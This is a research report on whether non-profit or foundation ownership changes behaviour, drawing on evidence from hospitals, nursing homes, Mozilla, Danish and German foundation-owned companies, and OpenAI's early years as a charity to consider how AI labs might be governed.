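Only a handful of AI labs have ever been non-profits, but researchers have compared thousands of hospitals and nursing homes under different owners. In American cities, nearly two-thirds of general hospitals are non-profit, and companies and governments own roughly equal shares of the rest. All three types of hospital treat many of the same illnesses, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays them on similar terms. Non-profit hospitals are closer to reinvestment-only companies than to charities that depend on gifts.

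### Deaths in hospital

In 2002 P.J. Devereaux, a cardiologist at McMaster University, led a review of studies comparing deaths in for-profit and non-profit hospitals, while Canadians were arguing over whether to allow more for-profit hospitals. His team screened 8,665 publications and blacked out the results before deciding which to include, so that nobody could choose studies based on their findings. The fifteen studies that qualified were all American and covered about 38 million patients admitted between 1982 and 1995.

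In the fourteen of these studies that covered adults, the pooled risk of death was 2% higher at for-profit hospitals than at non-profit ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.8%. For every 1,000 deaths at non-profit hospitals, there would have been about 1,020 among similar patients at for-profit ones. Six of the studies found significantly fewer deaths at non-profits, one found significantly fewer at for-profits, and seven found no clear difference. The remaining study, of 1.6 million maternity patients, found that the risk of death around birth was 9.5% higher at for-profit hospitals.

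Devereaux's team thought the excess risk at for-profit hospitals arose because they have less to spend on care. Their investors typically expect a return of 10% to 15%, they pay tax, and Medicare pays them no more than other hospitals. Two of the studies support this explanation. Their results already allowed for how ill the patients were, and also allowing for the number of skilled staff reduced the excess risk from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other. Thinner staffing may therefore account for a third to two-thirds of the gap. The team left staffing out of its main calculation because managers choose how many nurses to employ, and adjusting for that choice would hide one way owners affect patients.

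More recent research also finds thinner staffing at for-profit hospitals. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profits reported unsafe staffing, compared with 54% at non-profits, although the for-profits had much higher operating margins.

Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, raised two statistical objections to the 2% figure. First, Devereaux's review counted the same hospitals, and sometimes the same patients, several times, because many of its studies used the same Medicare records. Its total was more than 26,000 hospitals, but the United States has fewer than 6,000. Second, the review based its confidence intervals on the number of patients, although ownership varies by hospital. A million patients at 100 hospitals give only 100 cases of ownership to compare, so the published interval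 is too narrow.

Eggleston's team reviewed 31 studies of patient outcomes published since 1990 and tried to explain why they disagreed, rather than average their results. Most found no significant difference between non-profits and for-profits. Studies of heart patients tended to find worse outcomes at for-profits, while studies of deaths from all causes did not. The gap was smaller in data from the 1990s than from the 1980s. The journal version, *Hospital ownership and quality of care* (2008), reports that the pooled result depends on which studies are included and how much their hospitals overlap.

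The two teams disagree about how adjusting for patients' sickness on arrival affects the results. Eggleston's team found that studies with information on patients' other illnesses reported no significant gap, while studies without it reported worse results at for-profits. Devereaux's team looked at four studies that had each calculated the gap with and without this adjustment, and found that it favoured the non-profits, whose patients were sicker. A comparison within one study is better evidence because nothing else changes between the two calculations, but four studies is a small sample. Eggleston's team also warned that the studies with better illness data tended to be weaker in other ways.

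Whether for-profit or non-profit hospitals look better also depends on the outcome measured. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of heart-attack patients died during their first stay at a for-profit hospital, compared with 6.53% at a non-profit, but the for-profits' patients were more likely to be unexpectedly readmitted within 30 days.

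### Care in nursing homes

Nursing-home residents often cannot judge their care or complain about it, so a ban on paying out profit should matter more there than in hospitals. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant results favoured non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 studies had mixed results or found no significant difference. The review also pooled results for the four most commonly used measures.

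| Measure | Non-profit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number or training of staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Odds of a pressure ulcer (bedsore) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Odds of physical restraint | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

Non-profit nursing homes provide about 25 minutes more care per resident per day than for-profit homes and have about six fewer cases of bedsores per 1,000 residents. All four estimates favour non-profits by roughly 7% to 11%. The last two are not statistically significant because their margins of error are wider, so they don't show that non-profits are no better on those measures.

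The results behind these averages also varied widely. For staffing, about 92% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance, and none of the explanations Comondore's team had listed in advance accounted for it. Some for-profit homes must be better than many non-profit ones, so an owner's legal form is a poor guide to the quality of any single home.

*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used the official inspections of all 10,168 homes. For-profit homes provided lower quality in five of six categories but charged about 10% less. Some families may have knowingly chosen a cheaper home, in which case the lower quality is not evidence of cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer's model also predicts higher prices at non-profits, so the price difference doesn't show which explanation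 is right.

Studies disagree on whether death rates are higher in for-profit nursing homes. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* reports that in Australia the risk of death was 13% higher at for-profit homes in cities and 17% higher at those in inner regional areas, with no significant difference in unplanned hospital stays. But *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes several older American studies that favoured for-profit homes. One in Illinois found deaths 3% lower at for-profit homes, but it counted only deaths inside the home, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

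Reviews of health care as a whole tend to favor non-profits, as the nursing-home averages do. According to *Comparing public and private providers*, a survey of European research, *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) combined nine systematic reviews and found higher mortality and higher payments at for-profit providers than at private non-profits. It found no significant difference in efficiency or other measures of quality.

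### Owners do not choose at random

Owners choose where to build hospitals, and patients and their doctors choose among the hospitals nearby. A company may build where people are well insured, while a religious order may have built a century ago where people were poor. Any of these choices can create differences between non-profit and for-profit hospitals that are unrelated to how they are run, a problem researchers call selection.

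*Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compares hospital admissions among 400,040 American patients at dialysis clinics, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients at non-profit clinics had 5% fewer admissions than patients at for-profit ones. Adjusting for age, race, sex and time on dialysis reduced the gap to 4%, and also adjusting for region and how long the owner had held the clinic reduced it to 2%. The gap disappeared after a further adjustment for whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. This adjustment is fair because the clinic could not have influenced that earlier care. But about 30% of the patients were left out of that comparison because their records were incomplete, which may also have changed the result.

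Some differences remain after accounting for selection. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* reports similar death rates under both kinds of owner from 1998 to 2003, but a smaller share of patients at for-profit facilities were on the waiting list for a transplant. A successful transplant ends the need for dialysis, so the clinic loses a customer. This unusually direct financial incentive may explain the gap, but so could differences in which patients were fit for surgery.

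Researchers have tried several ways to separate the effect of ownership from selection.

| Design | What it deals with | What can still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting for patients' records | Age, diagnoses and other recorded differences | Frailty, poverty and anything else missing from the records |
| Following one city over time | Lasting differences between cities | Ownership shares change slowly, so there is little to measure |
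| Following a hospital through a sale | Lasting features of that hospital | Buyers choose their targets, and the patients may change after the sale |
| Comparing responses to a change in public payments | Lasting differences between types of owner | The change may affect each type's patients differently |

A hospital that converts from non-profit to for-profit looks like the best test of ownership's effect, because the building, the town and many of the staff stay the same. Devereaux's team excluded conversions because patients and treatments change over the same years and nobody knows how long a new owner takes to alter a hospital. Eggleston and colleagues included them and found that conversion studies did not differ systematically from other studies. If the gap between non-profit and for-profit hospitals came mostly from where each type chooses to operate, conversion studies should have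 found smaller effects. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the effects were small to begin with.

No design in the table is as strong as a randomised trial, and Comondore's team doubted that anyone would ever run one. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* instead applies Bradford Hill's guidelines, which epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation is causal. One guideline is consistency across studies, and three systematic reviews had all found worse care at for-profit homes. This agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but if for-profit homes attract poorer or sicker residents everywhere, every study will share the same bias.

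### Which services a hospital chooses to offer

Death rates may understate the effect of ownership, because doctors' training and the law push all hospitals to treat patients similarly once they arrive. A hospital can avoid patients who bring in little money much more easily by not opening a psychiatric emergency unit than by turning them away, which is difficult and sometimes illegal.

In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz compared more than 30 services at urban American hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and found that each type of owner specialised according to how profitable the services were. She concluded that differences in the hospitals' objectives explained this pattern better than for-profits' easier access to capital.

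Horwitz later updated the comparison with the economist Austin Nichols, using surveys of urban hospitals from 2014 to 2019 (Healthcare Economist, 2022). Government hospitals were the most likely to offer relatively unprofitable services, followed by non-profits and then for-profits, according to Medical Economics. The pattern was similar before the Affordable Care Act of 2010, so it persisted after the law expanded health insurance. Horwitz and Nichols could not say which type of hospital offers the best mix of services. A town needs profitable services such as heart surgery as well as relatively unprofitable ones such as psychiatric care.

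These results fit better than the death rates with the idea that a non-profit cares about something other than money. They also concern a decision that managers fully control, so they are a closer parallel to an AI lab's choice of products.

### Competition from for-profit neighbours

Non-profits might behave differently from for-profits only where competition permits it. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, tested this with data on 45 services at urban hospitals from 1988 to 2005. For each hospital, they measured the for-profit share of the surrounding market, giving more weight to large and nearby competitors. They called a market "high for-profit" if that share was above 15% and "low for-profit" if it was below 10%. They then estimated how likely hospitals of the same size, with similar local populations, were to offer each service in the two kinds of market.

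| Service | Usual profitability | Change for non-profits in high for-profit markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 percentage points |
| MRI scanning | High | +5.8 |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 |

Non-profits with many for-profit neighbours offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones. Home health care and skilled nursing are more revealing because their profitability changed. From about 1993 to 1997, Medicare paid well for both, and non-profits were more likely to offer them in markets with many for-profits. After Congress cut the payments in 1997, non-profits in those markets dropped them more sharply than non-profits elsewhere. Earlier work that Horwitz and Nichols cite, including Mark Duggan's 2000 study of public medical spending, also suggests that non-profits respond more strongly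 to opportunities for profit where for-profits are common.

Horwitz and Nichols think this happens because for-profits attract the profitable patients, leaving non-profits with a smaller surplus to pay for everything else. Newhouse proposed that a non-profit tries to treat as many people as it can while breaking even. With less surplus, such a hospital would have to add profitable services and close unprofitable ones. The alternative theory, that non-profits fill gaps left by the market, predicts that they would offer more unprofitable services. For-profit hospitals also had lower profit margins where non-profits were common, as one would expect if the non-profits were trying to expand care and not simply to make money.

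Another possible explanation is that for-profits settle in places where patients want heart surgery and can pay for it, so every hospital there offers more of it. Horwitz and Nichols reply that government and for-profit hospitals showed no clear change between the two kinds of market, but their estimates for government hospitals weaken this reply. Government hospitals in high for-profit markets were 4.8 points more likely to offer open-heart surgery, the same as non-profits, and 7.1 points more likely to offer MRI scans. These estimates are less certain because the study had fewer government hospitals, but they are not close to zero.

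Horwitz and Nichols also followed cities over time. As the for-profit share rose, non-profits moved in the expected direction on several services, but almost none of the results were statistically significant because that share hardly changes within a city. In a stronger check, they classified hospitals by their market in the first year of the data, before later arrivals could affect it, and got similar results. They accept that they have not proved cause and effect. They published the study as *Hospital ownership and medical services* (2009) and found the same pattern outside the cities in *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011).

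Cutler and Horwitz had suggested a more direct mechanism after studying two hospital systems that converted to for-profit, Wesley Medical Center and HealthONE in Denver. They thought that non-profit and government hospitals might copy a new for-profit competitor once they saw how it made money.

Competition moved non-profits noticeably towards for-profit behaviour, by five or six percentage points, but many non-profits in markets with a high share of for-profits still offered unprofitable care. Research on charity care is less favourable to non-profits. Eggleston's team reviewed 15 studies of care that loses money, such as treating people without insurance. Most found that for-profits provided less or found no difference, and the gap was small in studies that accounted carefully for competition between hospitals. In California, for-profits provided at least as much as non-profits, while in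 Florida they provided much less.

### What carries over to an AI lab

Nurse staffing is probably the closest parallel to safety work at AI labs. Skilled nurses are expensive, and patients seldom notice right away when a ward has too few of them. Customers likewise cannot see how many safety testers a lab employs. If labs have the same incentive to understaff, differences between them should appear in safety staffing before they appear in accidents.

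Accidents at AI labs will be much harder to compare than deaths in hospitals. Medicare records when its patients die, inspectors visit nursing homes, and researchers can combine results from thousands of sites, but they still disagree about whether a 2% difference exists. With perhaps a dozen leading AI labs and no common record of the harm their models cause, researchers could not detect a difference of that size. If non-profit status matters most where quality is hard to check, the gap between labs could be larger than the gap between hospitals, but it would also be harder to detect.

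The evidence on competition is discouraging for a non-profit AI lab. Horwitz and Nichols classed a hospital market as high for-profit when for-profit hospitals had a share of only 15%, and for-profit companies build most of the leading AI models. A non-profit lab selling to the same customers as these companies would feel pressure to offer whatever earns money and drop work that does not. Some non-profit hospitals can avoid for-profit rivals because hospitals compete for patients within a region, but AI labs sell worldwide and cannot avoid rivals this way.

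Raising capital is a bigger problem for AI labs than for hospitals. An established hospital seldom needs outside investment many times larger than its annual income, so Horwitz could plausibly attribute the differences she found to hospitals' goals rather than to how much money they could raise. The health-care studies provide little evidence about how a non-profit behaves when its next project costs more than it can earn or borrow.

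When hospitals and nursing homes cause harm, they mostly harm their own patients. If a patient develops a bedsore, the family may complain, sue or choose another home, so even an owner who cares only about profit has some reason to prevent it. That pressure is much weaker when an AI model harms people who never dealt with the lab that made it.

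## Mozilla and other companies owned by charitable foundations

Technology companies owned by charities resemble AI labs more closely than hospitals do, and Mozilla is the closest example. Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox, a free web browser that competes with those of Google, Apple and Microsoft. In a 2025 court filing, Mozilla described the company as a wholly owned subsidiary of the Mozilla Foundation, a charity, so in practice it is a reinvestment-only company. Charitable foundations own much larger companies in Denmark and Germany, and economists have studied the Danish ones for decades.

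### Who controls Mozilla and where its money goes

The Foundation owned Mozilla's companies directly until June 2026, when a second charity, Mozilla.org, took over the companies and the trademarks. According to Mozilla's public wiki, Mozilla.org sets long-term strategy and divides capital among the businesses, while the Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and makes charitable grants. Mozilla also promises on the wiki to "always remain non-profit owned and controlled", but its legal form does not guarantee this.

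Mozilla's money has mostly stayed in the business. In 2024 Mozilla Corporation paid the Foundation $23 million to use the trademarks, according to Clubic's French report on the group's accounts for that year, *50 millions d'utilisateurs perdus, Mozilla investit 1 milliard $ pour défier Google*. That was about 3% of the group's income. The payments matter far more to the Foundation, which in 2023 received $18.6 million in royalties from its companies and $7.8 million in donations and grants, according to Mozilla. The Foundation now gets an annual grant from Mozilla.org, so its charitable work still depends on the browser's commercial success.

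The table shows the whole group's income and spending in 2024. The "other" line is the total minus the named items.

| Income | $ million | Spending | $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Royalties from search engines | 498 | Software development | 290 |
| Investments | 95 | Administration | 164 |
| Subscriptions and advertising | 66 | Marketing | 86 |
| Other | 21 | Other programmes | 43 |
| | | Fundraising | 5 |
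| Total | 680 | Total | 588 |

Excluding investment income, the group took in $585 million and spent $588 million. In this it resembled the non-profit hospital Newhouse described, which spends what it earns on doing more and better work. The group's surplus came from its investments, which were worth $1.089 billion at the end of the year.

### One main customer since 2006

Firefox is free, so Mozilla's paying customers are mainly search companies, which pay to be the browser's default search engine. The Mozilla Foundation reported royalties of $527.6 million in 2021 and $510.4 million in 2022, so the 2024 figure continued a slow decline.

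Google pays most of this money, but its exact share is unclear. Clubic puts it at about 86% of the organisation's revenue, but all royalties together made up only 73% of total income, so Clubic must be using a narrower measure of revenue. If the figure covers royalties alone, Google paid about $428 million, or 63% of the group's income. If it covers everything Mozilla sold, including subscriptions and advertising, Google paid about $485 million, or 71%.

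Google already provided 85% of Mozilla Corporation's revenue in 2006, when that revenue was only $66.8 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*. Mozilla has since grown roughly tenfold without finding another customer of comparable size.

From 2014 to 2017 Firefox used Yahoo as its default search engine, a change Mozilla says it made partly to support competition in search. Some users switched back to Google, and others left Firefox altogether. Mozilla's owner had not changed and had no shareholders to satisfy, but it could not change users' preferences. Mozilla therefore depends on Google partly because Firefox users prefer Google's search engine. Mozilla's research, described in TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026), suggests that its revenue would also fall sharply if it replaced Google with Microsoft's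 Bing.

If Mozilla lost Google's payments and kept spending at 2024 levels, it would face a gap of roughly $340 million to $390 million a year, which its investments could cover for about three years. The money could run out sooner, because investment income would shrink as Mozilla sold its holdings, or last longer, because another search company would presumably pay something to be the default. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, expected Mozilla to shrink rather than live off its reserves. He testified in 2025 that losing the deal would mean "significant cuts across the company" and could start a "downward spiral", according to *Firefox could be doomed without Google search deal, says executive*.

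### Mozilla defends Google's payments in court

Muhlheim was testifying in an antitrust case against Google. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) recalled that Google had paid billions to lock up the most efficient places to reach users, including browsers. He barred Google from making exclusive deals for six years but let it keep paying for placement. He wrote that a ban on payments would do substantial and "in some cases, crippling" harm to distributors and consumers, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

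In August 2026 the American Antitrust Institute asked the appeals court for stronger remedies, objecting that Mehta had condemned payments for default placement but still allowed them (*AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy*, 2026). American competition authorities have also asked the court to overturn that part of his order. Mozilla replied that banning the payments could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (MediaPost, *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns*, 2026).

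In a strategy document, Mozilla (2025) recalls that in 2003 it promised the public and the tax authorities to "guard the open nature of the internet". It now defends payments from Google, which a court has found to be a monopolist. Mozilla has an obvious motive because it depends on those payments, but its argument may still be right. Without Firefox, people would have fewer alternatives to the browsers of the largest technology companies, and Judge Mehta accepted that banning the payments would harm distributors even though he had ruled against Google.

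Mozilla says its August brief supports neither side in the wider case, but it agrees with Google on one important point. In May 2026, Mozilla argued that the lower court was wrong to treat its contract with Google as exclusive in practice, according to MLex's *Mozilla tells US court agreement with Google not 'de facto exclusive agreement'* (2026). In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google vice president Mulholland (2026) cited Mozilla's testimony that it features Google because of Google's quality. A lab without shareholders could face the same conflict if regulators proposed a rule that would hurt the company providing most of its funding.

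### What Mozilla builds and what it cuts

Mozilla's attempts to earn money outside search have taken it into advertising. In June 2024 it bought Anonym, which sells advertising technology designed to protect privacy, for $31 million. Advertising is an uncomfortable business for Mozilla because privacy is Firefox's main selling point. Advertising and subscriptions together still brought in only about an eighth as much as search royalties in 2024.

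The ban on paying out profit did not prevent layoffs. Tech Times' *Mozilla Firefox 148 Lets You Shut Off AI Completely* (2026) mentions reports that Mozilla laid off 60 people in 2024, and Clubic reports that the Foundation laid off another 36 that October. The Foundation's accounts for that year list 73 direct employees, and tax data from Nonprofit Explorer show that it spent about $4 million more than its income. The group's financial troubles therefore affected the charity's work as well as its business.

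The company also recruits managers much as its rivals do. The head of Firefox, Ajit Varma, previously worked on making money from WhatsApp at Meta, according to Heise's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI*. Mozilla announced that two recent additions to the company's board had held senior jobs at firms including Uber and Microsoft. Firefox has only 3% to 4% of the desktop market and was losing millions of users a month in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Firefox Redesign Targets Broader Audience As Mozilla Pushes Beyond Privacy-Focused Users* (2026) describes an attempt to attract more users. Mozilla needs people to search through Firefox, so it has a reason to pursue growth even though no owner will collect the profit.

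AI is part of the same effort to find income. Mozilla's strategy document defines success as having all its organisations use AI to advance its principles and earning revenue from sources besides search. Because Mozilla has both aims, it is hard to tell whether a particular AI product is meant to advance its principles or raise money. Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups, including AI companies, and Mozilla.ai makes free tools for developers. Neither is trying to train a model that competes with the largest labs' models.

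Users objected when Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who became the company's chief executive in December 2025, said that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". Firefox 148, which Mozilla scheduled for 24 February 2026, gave them a single switch that blocks all current and future AI features. Mozilla says that attending to both mission and money lets it "invest patiently" and refuse "extractive approaches". The switch fits that claim, but commercial interest could also explain it more simply. The users who complained earn Mozilla royalties through their searches, and the AI features they could now block were not an important source of income.

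Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, has the same charitable owner as Firefox but depends largely on users' donations and volunteers' code, according to Mozilla. Its planned AI tools are optional, like Firefox's. This similarity is weak evidence that Google's money has not pushed Firefox into forcing AI on people.

A court order may have done more than ownership to widen Firefox's choice of partners. Mozilla's *Defending an open web* explains that, under Mehta's ruling, Google can no longer stop a browser from offering or promoting other search engines and AI services. About a year later, Firefox added the search engine Startpage in five European countries and AI answers from the company Exa (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). Mozilla denies that its earlier contract was exclusive in practice, so the timing could be a coincidence.

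### Mozilla on the five priorities

Mozilla's record is clearest on openness. It publishes Firefox's code and releases Mozilla.ai's tools for anyone to use. This costs Mozilla little, because Google pays for access to Firefox's users and would pay no more if the code were secret. An AI lab that sells access to its model could lose much of its income by releasing the weights. Mozilla's example therefore doesn't show that a reinvestment-only lab would be open if that meant losing much of its income.

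Privacy is Mozilla's closest equivalent to safety work. *An open letter to every family’s designated IT support*, published by Mozilla, links the company's lack of shareholders to a browser designed so that even Mozilla should not know which sites people visit. That principle rules out selling detailed browsing histories, which an ordinary owner might be tempted to do. Mozilla still makes its living by sending people to Google, whose search business runs on advertising. The published spending figures combine privacy work with other software development, so outsiders can't tell what share of the effort goes to privacy. Mozilla also runs 0DIN, a service that looks for security flaws in generative AI, which suggests that safety work is easier to support when customers will buy it.

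Mozilla's products show both restraint and commercial pressure. Mozilla provides little evidence about release speed, because it does not build frontier models and has never had to decide how long to hold one back. Its willingness to withdraw a profitable product because it is dangerous is also mostly untested. Leaving the browser market because it had run out of money would be a very different decision.

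### The industrial foundations of Denmark and Germany

Economists use "industrial foundation" for a foundation that controls a business, usually one its founder donated. Many also give money to research or other charitable causes. They are common in Denmark but rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from owning more than a fifth of a business. Some own nearly all of a company, while others keep control of one whose remaining shares trade on the stock market. The holdings below are approximate.

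| Company | Foundation's share of capital | Who holds most of the votes | Main other shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bosch, Germany (engineering) | 94% | A separate trust company, with 93% | The Bosch family |
| Zeiss, Germany (optics) | 100% | The foundation | None |
| Novo Nordisk, Denmark (medicines) | 28% | The foundation, with 77% | Stock-market investors |
| Carlsberg, Denmark (beer) | 30% | The foundation, with about three-quarters | Stock-market investors |

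Bosch and Zeiss are closer to Mozilla. Bosch's charitable foundation has nearly all the financial claim on the company but no vote. The partners of the trust company, who include current and former managers, control Bosch but have no comparable financial claim. This structure does not protect Bosch from falling demand among its customers. In 2025, when carmakers were buying fewer parts, it announced 13,000 further job cuts, mostly in Germany.

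Foundations control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, but outside shareholders also own publicly traded stock in both companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, resembles these foundations more than it resembles Mozilla's. Such a foundation can sell shares to raise capital and still keep control. In 2007, Carlsberg's foundation changed its charter so that it could own less than half of the capital while keeping a majority of the votes. The next year, the brewer issued new shares to help pay for its part of Scottish & Newcastle, a British rival. The foundation accepted a smaller share of the profit so that the company could grow.

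A foundation can also act quickly when the business does badly, so a listed company controlled by a charity doesn't necessarily ignore its share price or tolerate disappointing managers. Novo Nordisk fell behind the American company Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price dropped. In 2025 the company replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts. That October, after a dispute over how far to change the board, the chairman and six other directors said they would step down. The foundation used its votes to install new directors, led by its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen.

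### Research on foundation ownership

Since the 1990s, Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on a combined measure of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

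In this research, a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving for forty years, compared with about 10% for an ordinary company. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote these figures, but the two groups are not directly comparable, because founders usually give away established companies, which have already survived the years when most firms fail.

If every company had the same chance of surviving each year and 10% lasted forty years, the annual chance would be the fortieth root of 0.1, or about 94.4%. A company that came under foundation ownership at age thirty would need to survive only ten more years to reach forty, and its chance of doing so would be 0.944 to the power of ten, or about 56%. That is close to the often-cited 60%, even though the new owner has no effect on survival in this example. The example doesn't prove that the Danish gap arose this way, but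 it shows why a comparison must allow for each company's age when the foundation took over.

Lower borrowing and longer-serving managers can also be either good or bad for a company. A company with little debt can survive a bad year without asking lenders for help, but it may pass up worthwhile investments. A chief executive who expects to stay can start a ten-year project, but the same job security could protect an incompetent executive, especially if nobody with money at stake is pressing for a change.

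Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that foundation-owned ones performed at least as well as the rest. This is evidence against the theory that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be efficient. It is also evidence against the idea that foundations mostly protect bad managers, since that should lower their companies' earnings. But listed companies have other shareholders, who can complain, and share prices, which reflect investors' opinion of the managers. Mozilla and Bosch have neither public shareholders nor a share price, so the result is weaker evidence about them.

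*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that those whose foundation leaders were more separate from the company's managers tended to perform better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that directors who stand apart from the business judge it by its results, much as an investor would. At an AI lab, this separation could make a foundation better at demanding profit without making it better at demanding safety.

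None of these studies randomly assigned companies to foundations, and most of the evidence comes from one small country with its own laws and long experience with foundation ownership. The studies mainly measured survival, finances and employment, and don't show whether foundation-owned companies did less harm to outsiders or withheld profitable but dangerous products.

The research supports a modest hypothesis to test on AI labs, which is that removing private owners can help a company plan for the longer term but still leaves it dependent on its customers and main payer. Reserves could reduce that dependence, as Mozilla's investments do to some extent. But Mozilla's portfolio is less than 0.2% of the roughly $637 billion of computing power that Anthropic has contracted to buy, so a frontier lab would struggle to save enough to survive the loss of a major backer.

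## OpenAI from charity to capped-profit company, 2015 to 2022

OpenAI was purely a charity for its first three years, then took on investors under largely the same leadership. That makes it the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how legal form affects an AI lab, although the technology and the competition changed too.

### What OpenAI did as a charity

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said it would try to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including its co-chairs Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had committed $1 billion.

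OpenAI never received most of the announced $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much larger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. In March 2024, after Musk had sued, OpenAI (2024) said it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, gives a total of $130.5 million, about 13% of the announced figure.

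Civic Intelligence lists the charity's revenue and expenses by year.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 31.9 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| 2021 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

The 2018 revenue includes $20 million that a donor had pledged the year before, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its tax return. Without it, the charity would have taken in about $30 million in a year when it spent $51.5 million. It ended 2018 with $2.2 million in net assets, about two weeks' spending. Altman told Musk that December that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, so he was presumably counting on further gifts or on the investors he was already courting.

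The charity could not offer staff shares in itself, so it offered shares in other companies. In 2016 a typical recruit got a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, and could take the bonus as stock in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, or Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. Altman had liked this idea from the start because the researchers' reward would be "uncorrelated to what they build". But Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year, and by January 2018 Brockman reported that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing people.

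Testifying for OpenAI, Clark (2018) told Congress that it had produced new algorithms and their code, tools for other researchers, work on policy and safety, and a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI sold none of this and gave much of it away, but the founders had never meant to do so forever. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to the others that sharing everything helped with recruitment for the time being, but that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI and was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

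In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter. It accepted a primary duty to humanity and predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case and would itself judge which rivals were safety-conscious, so an outsider could hardly have enforced the promise. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, which is difficult without racing. OpenAI left the promise to assist a rival out of a new set of principles in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

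OpenAI's best-known act of restraint was the staged release of GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers outside OpenAI had released their own copy.

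The GPT-2 delay is weaker evidence about charities than it seems, because OpenAI had been planning a first round of investment since the previous spring. It announced its for-profit company less than a month after withholding the model, and then released the full model under the new structure.

### Why the founders gave up on donations

The founders' private messages show how they came to want investors. Some emerged in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI published others in its defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Both sides had reason to choose messages that helped their case, and some passages are blacked out.

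In June 2017 Sutskever explained that researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, so a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. In July he asked to go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million and that running it for a year would cost another $5 million to $6 million.

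The charity took in $33 million in 2017, so it could probably have paid for that, but the later bills were a problem. Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Even the full $1 billion pledge would have covered a tenth of $10 billion.

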